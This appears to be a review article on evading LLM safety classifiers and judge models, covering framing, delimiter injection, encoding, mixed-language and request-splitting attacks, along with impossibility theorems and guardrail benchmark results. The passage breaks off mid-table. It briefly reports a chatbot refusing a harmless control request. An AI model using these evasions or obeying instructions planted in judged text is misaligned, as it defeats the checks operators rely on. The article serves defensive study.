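# Attacks on LLM judge models adapted from attacks on text classifiers

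## Classifiers, judge models and the ways text can mislead them

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce far more text than people can check, so developers leave most of the checking to other models, which decide whether a request or an answer is acceptable. A safety classifier is a model trained only to label text as harmful or harmless. A judge model is a general language model that labels, scores or compares texts using a rubric, a written set of criteria, in its prompt. Either one serves as a guardrail when it screens the requests or answers of a deployed system.

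Evasion means changing a text so that a classifier or judge misjudges it, while keeping the text's meaning the same. Spammers were doing this decades ago, long before LLMs, by misspelling product names to get past filters. Judge models handle misspellings, foreign languages and odd formats far better than those filters did, so some of the old techniques should fail against them. But unlike a spam filter, a judge model follows instructions in ordinary language, so it may also follow instructions written into the text it is judging.

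In practice, guardrails combine several methods. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, list banned phrases, trained classifiers, a second model acting as judge and, for systems that run code or call tools, a monitor that can stop an action. They add that guardrails err both by letting forbidden text through and by blocking permitted text.

### How a verdict comes about

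To build a traditional classifier, a developer collects thousands of texts, labels them under a policy and trains a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier is not given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. The advantage of this approach is speed. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier of 0.3 billion parameters that labels the request, the answer, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in a single pass, without generating any text. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.) The paper reports scores competitive with those of guard models 23 to 90 times its size.

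A judge gets the rule in writing. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it as a function:

R = P(X, C)

X is the text or texts to judge. C is the evaluation context, which consists of the instructions and criteria, any worked examples, the template that combines them, and sometimes the earlier conversation. P is the language model with its fixed weights, and R is its output. If X is one text, R is an absolute verdict, such as a label or a score. If X is two texts, R is a preference between them, and if there are more, R can be a ranking. R may also include a written rationale.

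The model receives X and C as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which LLMs process text, although the formula shows them as separate inputs. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which joins the instruction, policy and content end to end in one prompt. Only the wording and a few delimiters show the model where the instructions end and the text to be judged begins.

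A judge's rubric can matter as much as the model. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the same harmful answers under two rubrics. They put a short refusal in front of each otherwise unchanged answer. Under a generic rubric, the judge changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts to "safe". Under a stricter rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and grade only usable content, it changed 1.7%. A robustness figure for a judge therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

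Some models fall between classifier and judge. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a general model from Meta on labelled requests and answers, but they put the list of harm categories in its prompt, where a developer can replace it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models accept any policy a developer writes, and so does the guard in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026). These models are trained as safety classifiers but, like judges, are exposed to whatever the prompt contains.

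Many such models end in a yes/no question, and the verdict then comes down to two numbers. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, asks whether an answer complies with a harmful request and compares two of those probabilities:

p(harm) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.45 and No 0.15, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other tokens. Then p(harm) is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. If the operator sets the threshold t at 0.5, the verdict is "harmful". Equivalently, the verdict is "harmful" when the logit of Yes exceeds that of No by at least ln(t / (1 − t)), which is zero at t = 0.5. Logits are the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. In this example the gap between the two logits is ln 3, about 1.1, so any change to the text that reduces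 the gap by more than that reverses the verdict, even if the text is just as harmful as before.

The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, uses the same ratio with two adjustments, a temperature T and a constant α:

p(harm) = (p(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (p(Yes)^(1/T) + p(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

Raising T above 1 or α above 0 moves the score towards one half, so the model looks less certain, but neither change can move the score past one half. The team's own tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which make the formula the same as Gao's.

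The position of the verdict in the output also matters. The ShieldGemma prompts instruct the model to answer Yes or No before giving its reasoning, and since a language model writes from left to right, that reasoning cannot change the verdict. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a fast mode that returns a label directly, a slow mode that works through the policy rule by rule, and a hybrid mode that stops early if confidence in the initial label is high. Reasoning before the verdict can help the model detect a disguise, but it also gives the attacker more text to influence.

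### Requests, answers and offline scores

Some guardrails check the user's request before the main model answers. Others check the model's answer, either before the user receives it or as it appears. Offline, researchers use judges to score stored answers in benchmarks, and developers use them in training to supply rewards or filter examples.

Inan and colleagues treated classifying requests and classifying answers as separate tasks, to their knowledge for the first time, because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. Changing the wording of the prompt was enough to switch their model between the two tasks. Under the ShieldGemma policy, a request must neither contain forbidden content nor seek it, so a harmless-looking request that tries to manipulate the model is a violation. An answer is judged only by its content, with the request as context. Some guardrails check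 requests for the attempt at manipulation itself. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 guardrails, tests jailbreak detection separately from content moderation. In the jailbreak test, a guardrail should flag a jailbreak even if the jailbreak would fail on the model behind the guardrail. In content moderation, the best classifiers and the best general models had similar detection rates, at 93–96%, but the classifiers were about five times faster.

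If a guardrail misses a harmful request, the main model may still refuse it or a guardrail on answers may catch the result, but a harmful answer that gets past the second guardrail reaches the user. False alarms at either stage affect ordinary users, and even a low rate matters at the scale of a chatbot. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's classifiers for requests and answers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes that increase and a 23% rise in computation as an obstacle to deployment. The successor system it presents flagged 0.05% of traffic.

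One remedy is to screen everything with a fast model and send only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one. OpenAI does this in some domains, and in one design by Cunningham and colleagues, the fast model sent about 10% of traffic to the second model. A false alarm from the fast model only uses extra computing time, but a miss is worse because the more accurate model never receives the text.

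Researchers disagree about whether missed attacks or false alarms are worse. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guarding the Guardrails* that missed attacks are worse, since a false alarm only blocks a harmless request. Amer and colleagues are more concerned about false alarms, because the blocked text may be a warning or remedy that somebody needed. Treating missed attacks as the worse error probably suits a filter for weapons recipes better than one for medical questions.

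In offline evaluation, a judge that misses harmful answers makes a model look safer than it is, and one that flags harmless answers makes an attack look stronger than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,442 human-verified answers, warns that comparisons of attacks and models can become artefacts of the judge, because attacks distort answers in ways that the judge's validation data did not cover. In training, a judge that passes harmful answers rewards the model for writing them.

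Attackers also have less control over the text that an answer judge reads, because a user decides every character of a request but another model writes the answer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, describe two ways to influence that answer. The attacker may control the model that writes it, for instance by fine-tuning it, or may craft a request that leads somebody else's model to add material aimed at the judge. They knew of no earlier study of such requests and could say only that they were very likely to work on some models. Eiras and colleagues, Gao, and Zhou and colleagues all test judges by editing stored answers themselves. This isolates the judge's weakness, but it limits what the results prove about real attacks, because a chatbot's user mostly cannot edit the answer directly.

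Many answer judges receive the request along with the answer. Cunningham and colleagues designed their "exchange classifiers" this way because an answer in coded language may look harmless without the request that set up the code. However, including the request also lets an attacker show the judge text of their own choosing. How far they can exploit this also depends on their level of access, which can range from seeing only the judge's verdicts to having its full weights.

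### Safety judges and quality judges

Much of the research on attacking judges concerns quality judges, which grade how good an answer is. Attackers of these judges want a higher score or a win over a rival answer. Zhou and colleagues cite short phrases that raise the score of the text they follow, optimised token sequences that reverse a pairwise preference, and constant replies that won automatic leaderboards.

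Attacking a safety judge is harder than attacking a quality judge. An attack on a quality judge succeeds completely if an empty answer gets a top score, but an attack on a safety judge has to keep the harmful content intact, because a text without it should pass anyway. Any increase in a quality score also helps the attacker, whereas a safety verdict changes only when the text crosses a threshold. High success rates against quality judges are therefore weak evidence about safety judges. They show that irrelevant text can change a judge's output, but not whether it can change a safety judge's output enough while the harmful content is still present.

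### Five families of evasion

Giarrusso and colleagues sorted jailbreak techniques into seven families by mechanism, drawing on earlier taxonomies and on 1,364 conversations in which 48 people on a master's course in Rome attacked a language model. The target model answered requests and did not judge text, so the success rates do not carry over to judge models. The mechanisms are still useful for sorting evasion techniques by which step in reaching a verdict they disrupt.

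Role-play and other framing attacks make harmful content look harmless by surrounding it with a role, story, stated purpose or polite text. The judge receives all the harmful content in plain language but misapplies the rubric because the framing suggests an exception. This was the most common approach in Rome, where impersonation or fiction appeared in 696 of the conversations.

Context overloading adds so much other text that the classifier or judge gives the harmful part little weight or doesn't read it. Sometimes the harmful part goes unread because the input is truncated. Gao, for example, cut every answer to its first 512 tokens before scoring, so nothing after that point could affect the verdict.

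Attacks on delimiters imitate or disrupt the marks between C and X, so that the judge model treats part of the text it is judging as instructions. A classifier with no written instructions in its input has no such boundary to attack, so this family borrows least from attacks on the older filters.

Encoding rewrites content in a form that can be turned back into plain text, such as altered characters or a cipher. It interferes with the model's first step, recovering meaning from the tokens. The technique is useful to an attacker only if the recipient can decode what the judge cannot, so the vulnerable setup is a weak guardrail in front of a strong model.

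Mixing languages also makes a text's meaning harder for a judge to recover, whether the text switches between languages or has a part moved into a language with little training data. Such text also fits the judge's training data less well; the ShieldGemma Team, for example, limited its synthetic training topics to English. Giarrusso and colleagues classify rare languages as a form of encoding, but a strong judge may not need to decipher the text. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. Its verdicts on harmful compliance matched one human annotator's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect).

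### Counting the errors

Suppose people label 200 answers and a judge labels the same 200. The counts are invented.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to people | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless, according to people | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, is 80% here. The false negative rate, the share of harmful answers that the judge passes as harmless, is 20%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

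The flip rate is calculated over the 80 answers that the judge flagged correctly. If someone alters these answers without removing the harm and the judge then passes 24 of them, the flip rate is 30%. If the 20 earlier misses stay misses, the false negative rate rises from 20% to 44%. That is an increase of 24 percentage points rather than 30, because the false negative rate is calculated over all 100 harmful answers. A flip rate can also be based on very few answers. Gao reports a flip rate of 100% for one judge, but that judge had flagged only 6% of the harmful answers before they were altered, so the rate is based on just 16 answers.

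Some judges give different verdicts on identical input. Zhou and colleagues scored the original answers three times and took the share with any disagreement as a "noise floor". It was 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.8% for DeepSeek-Chat. DeepSeek-Chat's flip rates never exceeded 3.5%, so they cannot be attributed to the alterations. Zhou and colleagues also measured flips in the other direction, where added text makes a harmless refusal look dangerous.

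Attack success rate, the share of attempts counted as successful, needs the most care because an automated judge usually does the counting. A jailbreak study counts a success when the judge labels an answer harmful, whereas a study of attacks on the judge counts one when the judge passes a harmful text. Evading the judge therefore lowers the reported success rate of a jailbreak. If the 200 answers came from 200 jailbreak attempts, the success rate would be 50% by human labels and 45% by the judge's. After the alteration, the judge flags 66 answers and the reported rate falls to 33%, although the answers are as harmful as before.

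Gao proposes multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the unaltered answers, that gives 45% × 89%, or 40%, which removes the ten false alarms but still omits the twenty answers the judge missed. Dividing by recall, 40% / 80%, gives the true rate of 50%. This works only if the recall figure holds for the answers being judged, and evasion changes recall. In the example, recall drops from 80% to 56%, and a researcher who checked the judge only on unaltered text would not know about the drop.

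## What theory says about the limits of filters

Language models learn to read from enormous amounts of text, but learn what to refuse from a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the result mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training covers fewer forms of text than the model can understand. For example, a chatbot may be able to follow a request in a cipher, but its developers never trained it to refuse one.

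Wei and colleagues tested the idea on three chatbots, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In one test, the requests and answers were in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of these requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, complied with only 3% because it mostly couldn't read the text, and 91% of its answers were unclear.

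They proposed a separate explanation for jailbreaks, called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. Researchers still use both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds the hypothesis that a model that resists several attack techniques individually can fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

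### Decoding failures and influence failures

Unlike a chatbot, a judge labels text meant for another reader, which is the main model if the text is a request or a person if it is an answer. Three sets of forms a text can take therefore matter: R, the forms the intended reader can understand; J, the forms the judge can understand; and S, the forms in which the judge reliably applies its policy. S lies inside J and is smaller because of mismatched generalisation.

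A decoding failure occurs when the intended reader can understand a harmful text that the judge cannot, meaning the text is in R but outside J. An operator can guard against this by telling the judge to flag whatever it cannot read, but this causes false alarms on inputs such as rare languages and unusual file formats.

If the text is in J but outside S, the judge can recover the harmful meaning, but its training doesn't ensure the right verdict. Other features of the text, such as a respectable stated purpose or an instruction aimed at the judge, can then lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which is an influence failure. Competing objectives also contribute, since a judge's training to follow instructions can conflict with applying its policy.

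No judge can be fully immune to influence from the text it judges, because its verdict has to depend on that text. Operators want only the harm in a text to affect the verdict. Amer and colleagues, citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, note that in older kinds of injection attack, the software that executes commands can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. Language models lack such a boundary, and their responsiveness to unfamiliar instructions is also part of what makes them useful. According to *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), the company TypeSafe warns that irrelevant content lowers the accuracy of Jev, its model for answering set questions about a text, and that adversarial content can change Jev's answers. TypeSafe gives no figures for either effect.

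Encoding and mixed languages mainly cause decoding failures, and Giarrusso and colleagues also trace encoding attacks to mismatched generalisation. Role-play, other framing and attacks on delimiters work by influencing the judge, so they succeed only if it can interpret the framing or the embedded instruction. Context overloading can cause a decoding failure if the judge doesn't read the harmful part, or influence the judge if it gives that part too little weight.

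### What a larger judge should change

A weak filter cannot flag what it cannot decode, so Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the underlying model. By the same argument, if an operator replaces a small judge with a larger one and keeps the same main model, decoding failures should become rarer, because J grows to cover more of R. The advantage may shrink when the operator upgrades the main model, because that enlarges R.

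Size alone does not extend S in the same way. A larger judge understands more ciphers, more languages and subtler instructions, so the text has more ways to influence it. An instruction in Base64, for example, affects only a judge that can decode it. Influence failures will therefore not necessarily become rarer as judges grow, and some could become more common.

The 2023 results only partly fit this prediction. Encoded requests worked better on the more capable models, but one popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, which probably explains Claude's result better than size does. Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play, apparently as a side effect of that training. All these figures come from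 chatbots, so the predicted effect of size on judges still has to be tested in experiments on judges.

A good test would use judges of several sizes from one model family, with the same rubric and similar training. The prediction holds if misses on encoded text fall steadily with size and misses caused by framing or embedded instructions do not. If both fall with size, the distinction has little practical value. Testers can also ask the judge to restate each text in plain language. If the judge restates the harm correctly but still passes the text, the miss was not a decoding failure.

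### The theorem on fast filters

More training examples would help a small filter with known ciphers. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no amount of training would be enough, if a certain cryptographic assumption is true. Put informally, its main theorem is that no request filter that runs much faster than one of these models can tell adversarial requests from innocent ones.

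The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that is quick to create but takes a set, much longer time to open, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers proposed such puzzles in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. The original design relies on a calculation that nobody knows how to speed up by doing several steps at once. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible, so the theorem is conditional.

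People can word an innocent request in many ways, and their choice of wording is partly random. In principle, an attacker can use that freedom to hide a locked instruction in a request that looks like any other. Ball and colleagues construct a model that checks its input for such an instruction, takes the time to unlock it, and follows it. A much faster filter cannot unlock the instruction in time, and without unlocking it the filter cannot distinguish the request from an innocent one.

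If a filter cannot distinguish these attacks from harmless requests, it must flag almost the same share of each. A filter with a false alarm rate of 1% would therefore catch about 1% of the attacks, and it could catch all of them only by blocking nearly all harmless requests too.

However, the theorem proves only that such models exist, not that any model now in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly become real ones. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, although such examples don't show how many contrived weaknesses never became real.

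The theorem also doesn't show how hard it would be to attack an ordinary model. The attack is easy in the proof because the model already looks for hidden instructions. Against a model that doesn't, an attacker would have to find something else that the model can compute and the filter can't, which might be easy or very hard.

Speed is another condition. Ball and colleagues defend it by asking why anyone would use an untrusted model if they had a trusted filter of equal power. A small classifier such as GLiGuard would probably meet the condition in front of any large chatbot, but a large general model acting as judge might not. The paper has separate theorems for stronger filters and for filters that read answers:

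| What the filter reads | Computing time the filter may use | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Much less than the model | The model is specially built, and time-lock puzzles exist |
| The request | Any feasible amount | The model and the attacker share a secret key, and some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| The request | Any feasible amount | The model has a public key that the attacker uses, and public-key encryption is secure |
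| The request and the answer | More than the model, within feasible limits | The harm is not detectable from the text, and time-lock puzzles exist |

Another theorem covers filters that rewrite requests instead of blocking them. It applies if a hidden signal can survive the rewriting, as a robust watermark would.

The theorem on answers is the most relevant to judges that read answers, but its conditions are demanding. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter on answers is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, so they define harm by an imaginary oracle that represents an answer's consequences in the world and that the filter cannot consult. Their example of harm that is hard to see is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A weapons recipe is different, because the person who asked for it has to be able to use it. If the recipe is encoded,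 that person needs the key, and a judge with the same key and equal ability could read it too.

The filters in these theorems all suffer decoding failures, since they cannot extract the hidden meaning. The proofs don't cover text that persuades or instructs the filter, so a judge with all the computing time it needs could still suffer influence failures. The theorems also don't explain why a judge would miss harmful text in Base64, because any computer can decode Base64 almost instantly and a judge that fails to do so lacks training rather than time.

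The main theorem supports the conclusion that nobody can guarantee that a fast filter will protect every model if they must treat the model as a black box. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes a broader claim, presenting the result as proof that systems with such filters "can never be completely safe".

### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broader claim that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, announced the proof in June 2026, after *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it.

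The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Vassilev represents a guardrail as a checker C(T, p), which returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a valid proof of it. He then looks for a true statement that the checker can never confirm, and chooses this one:

T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

Here x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so together they can output only finitely many prompts. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words and the result is still forbidden. So T must be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

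Suppose that n is one million and that the checker could confirm T for some x. A program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one the checker accepts, and output the x that proof is about. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, then a program of 10,020 bits outputs x, but the checker has confirmed that every such program is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm T for any x when n is one million.

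Up to this point, the argument is essentially Chaitin's. The next step, from an unprovable statement to a prompt that gets past the guardrail, is weak. T is about how far x can be compressed, and a guardrail doesn't need to determine that to detect that x is harmful.

Vassilev's theorem can apply even when a filter blocks every forbidden prompt. For example, if a policy forbids every prompt containing a certain phrase, there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the theorem applies and some true statements about their compressibility are impossible to prove. But a filter that searches for the phrase still blocks them all. Amer and colleagues prove a matching result for outputs, showing that a guard that makes no errors always exists for a policy of banned phrases. Vassilev's own definition raises the same difficulty, because he defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems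 unacceptable and blocks", which means that none of them can get through.

The premises fit a learned judge even less well. Vassilev's checker requires a proof and never accepts a false statement, whereas a judge works with probabilities and is sometimes wrong, so it can flag a prompt that nobody could prove to be harmful. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any finite blacklist lets through some dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. A judge also has a finite number of parameters, but it generalises from its training and can flag texts that appear on no list.

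Since real models accept prompts of limited length, Vassilev adds a version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts. In one of the two cases in its proof, T is false, so the checker is right not to confirm it. A limit on length also means that a perfect filter exists in principle, because a table could list the correct verdict for every possible prompt. The table would be far too large to build, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of only 100 tokens. Vassilev is right that nobody could test every prompt, but the reason is the number of prompts rather than incompleteness.

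Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's paper and states the premises more explicitly. Hasan's verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements. The statement it cannot prove is that a system's behaviour complies with the policy and that a description of that behaviour is hard to compress. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour. But a verifier that cannot prove both claims together may still prove compliance alone, so the conclusion does not follow for every policy. Where it did hold, the verifier would raise false alarms rather than miss attacks.

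Amer and colleagues have a stronger basis for a related conclusion. They consider a model that can output any string of any length, and a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some algorithm always reaches the right verdict in finite time. Policies about what a program will do when it runs are generally undecidable, and any guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs, even if the guard is a language model.

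A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. For any probability distribution over outputs, it can pass only the permitted outputs in a finite set that covers, say, 99.9% of the probability, and block everything else. This guard never passes a forbidden output and blocks a permitted one at most 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues show that such guards exist for every policy, although no single algorithm can construct them all for an undecidable policy.

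### From guarantees to costs

A low average error is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the inputs. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for the expected loss each time somebody uses the system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage such an output does. Suppose that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and that attackers succeed 5% of the time. That makes five successful attacks per million uses, whatever the guard's average error on ordinary traffic.

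Developers can measure σ for a fixed set of attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to choose a judge's prompt with a statistical guarantee on the rate of missed attacks. In the simplest case, if a judge catches all of 300 attacks drawn at random from a fixed mix, its miss rate on that mix is below 1% with 95% confidence. The guarantee lapses if the mix, the users or the judge model changes. It also doesn't cover attackers who adapt, since they can move to forms of attack that the examples did not include, as they can with safety training. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that a single violation refutes a claim of safety, but no finite list of passed tests covers every input.

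Vassilev's practical advice starts from the same asymmetry and holds despite the problems with his proof. He recommends that developers search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim, he told NIST, is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. His proof gives attackers no method for finding working prompts, which he finds somewhat reassuring, but that isn't evidence that such prompts are hard to find.

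An attacker who wants money needs the attack to earn more than it costs. If an exploit costs F to find and each use brings in g and costs c, the attacker breaks even after F / (g − c) uses. An exploit that costs $10,000 to find and earns a net $10 per use breaks even after 1,000 uses. A universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, reaches that number sooner, as does an attack that transfers to other systems. Vassilev told NIST that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system with the same weakness. Fast updates help the defender end the exploit before the attacker recovers the cost of finding it. They do much less against someone who needs only one answer, such as a single weapons recipe, and will spend whatever they have to get it.

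## Tests of encoding and mixed languages

A small classifier relies heavily on familiar tokens. A common word is usually split into one or two tokens that appeared thousands of times in the training data, but replacing a letter with a digit or inserting a symbol breaks the word into fragments that rarely appeared together there. A cipher removes the familiar words altogether. Transliteration, which writes one language in another's alphabet, has a similar effect on a classifier trained on the language only in its usual script. Switching languages keeps the words whole, but the new language may not be in the training data. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, adds that switching languages within a sentence weakens keyword filters.

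A judge model has usually been trained on far more languages and formats than a small classifier, and it can often decode or translate a text before applying its rubric. An encoding helps an attacker only if the main model can decode it and the judge can't.

### A decoder in front of a small classifier

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) measured how encoding affects a very small classifier. Their guardrail first looks for Base64 and decodes it into plain text. An embedding model with 33 million parameters then converts the request into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier trained on 26,000 prompts turns those numbers into a probability of harm. The guardrail blocks any request that scores at least 0.25.

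With the decoder, the classifier caught all 100 harmful prompts in Base64, with an average score of 0.63. Without the decoder, it caught 7%, with an average score of 0.09, because the embedding model represents encoded text much like harmless text. Detection therefore depended almost entirely on the decoder. Such a decoder helps only with formats its developers anticipated, and the test included only Base64.

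The guardrail also caught all 60 prompts that added optimised nonsense to a harmful request but left the request itself in plain words. At the default threshold, it caught none of the 60 prompts made with DrAttack, a published method that splits a harmful request into parts and puts them in a harmless-looking template.

Splitting a request doesn't encode it, since every word stays readable. The weakness probably lies in how the embedding model summarises a text:

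e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Each h is the vector for one token, n is the number of tokens, and e is the summary that the classifier receives. Every token counts equally, so a long, benign template can outweigh a few harmful fragments. Ahmed and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the benign framing weakens the harmful signal.

Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 split requests, but a threshold of 0.04 caught only 75% and one of 0.07 caught none. Ahmed and colleagues found the 0.03 value by trying thresholds on these same prompts, so the result doesn't predict how well it would work on new ones. They also report that most of the split requests scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is inconsistent with a threshold of 0.03 catching all of them.

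The effect on harmless traffic is just as unclear. Ahmed and colleagues report no false alarms at a threshold of 0.03 among 2,000 harmless prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. But they also report 95.2% precision and 95.9% recall at the default threshold of 0.25. With roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this implies that the classifier flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Any prompt that scores above 0.25 also scores above 0.03, so lowering the threshold cannot reduce false alarms on the same prompts. Unless the two tests used different harmless prompts, one of the results must be wrong. Even zero false alarms in 2,000 prompts is compatible with a false alarm rate of about 0.15%, or 1,500 per million harmless requests. Ahmed and colleagues also tested no live traffic.

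One proposal is to use the lower threshold only for prompts with signs of this kind of attack, such as a claim to be doing research. This would spare most users the extra false alarms, but real researchers and students would still face them.

The Base64 result can be combined with older figures to show why the main model matters. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the filter passes the request and the main model then complies:

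P(success) = P(filter passes) × P(model complies, if passed)

Without its decoder, Reflex-Guard let through 93% of the encoded requests. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests in Base64 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 3%. Multiplying the filter's pass rate by these compliance rates gives an attack success rate of about 32% against GPT-4 and 3% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. For plain English requests to GPT-4, the rate is about 0.1%, since the filter missed about 4% and GPT-4 complied with 3%. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the two studies used different requests and the chatbots are old, but they show how upgrading the main model can make an unchanged filter much less useful.

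### Altered Russian text

Few people write to a chatbot in Base64, but many type in capitals, forget to switch their keyboard layout or write Russian in Latin letters. A guardrail that treats such text as suspicious will block harmless users. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) therefore measured both false positives and false negatives. Their classifier has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 464,092 Russian and English examples, including 38,729 that the team had altered in one of eight ways.

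The team altered harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because a model that saw scrambled letters only in harmful examples could learn to flag them without learning to read them. Where it could, the team also paired harmful examples with harmless ones on related subjects, such as drugs with pharmacology, so that the subject alone wouldn't determine the label. It is hard to tell how much altering the harmless examples helped. One experiment compared altering only requests with altering both requests and answers, but it didn't measure that effect.

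For the main test, the team altered each of 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests in eight ways. The model's training had not included some of these kinds of alteration.

| Alteration | In training | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
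| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Replaced characters | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

Across all eight alterations, misses rose to 12.3% and false alarms to 13.9%. Informal rewriting was the most effective alteration for attackers. It changes the wording rather than scrambling the characters, so unfamiliar tokens can't fully explain the errors. The wrong keyboard layout was worst for harmless users, with more than a quarter of their requests flagged.

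An earlier version of the model missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Its training examples had used a slightly different key-to-letter mapping from the test. After the team corrected the mapping and rebalanced the altered examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%, although the two versions also differed in other ways. In another early experiment, removing this kind of example from training raised the miss rate from 35.7% to 62.6%. The model seems to have learned particular substitutions rather than a general ability to undo them. If so, an attacker can switch to an unfamiliar substitution each time the developer adds the last one to the training data.

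Adding more altered data also failed to reduce missed harmful requests and false alarms together. Over six rounds of additions, the model tended to flag more altered harmless requests when it caught more altered harmful ones, and fewer when it caught fewer. Oblakov and colleagues kept the model at 0.6 billion parameters, so they could not tell whether the limit came from the data or the model's size.

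Their comparison of 15 guardrails gives some evidence on size. It includes Qwen3Guard-Gen, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason and Llama Guard 3, each in more than one size.

| Classifier | Parameters | Missed, unaltered | Missed, altered | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
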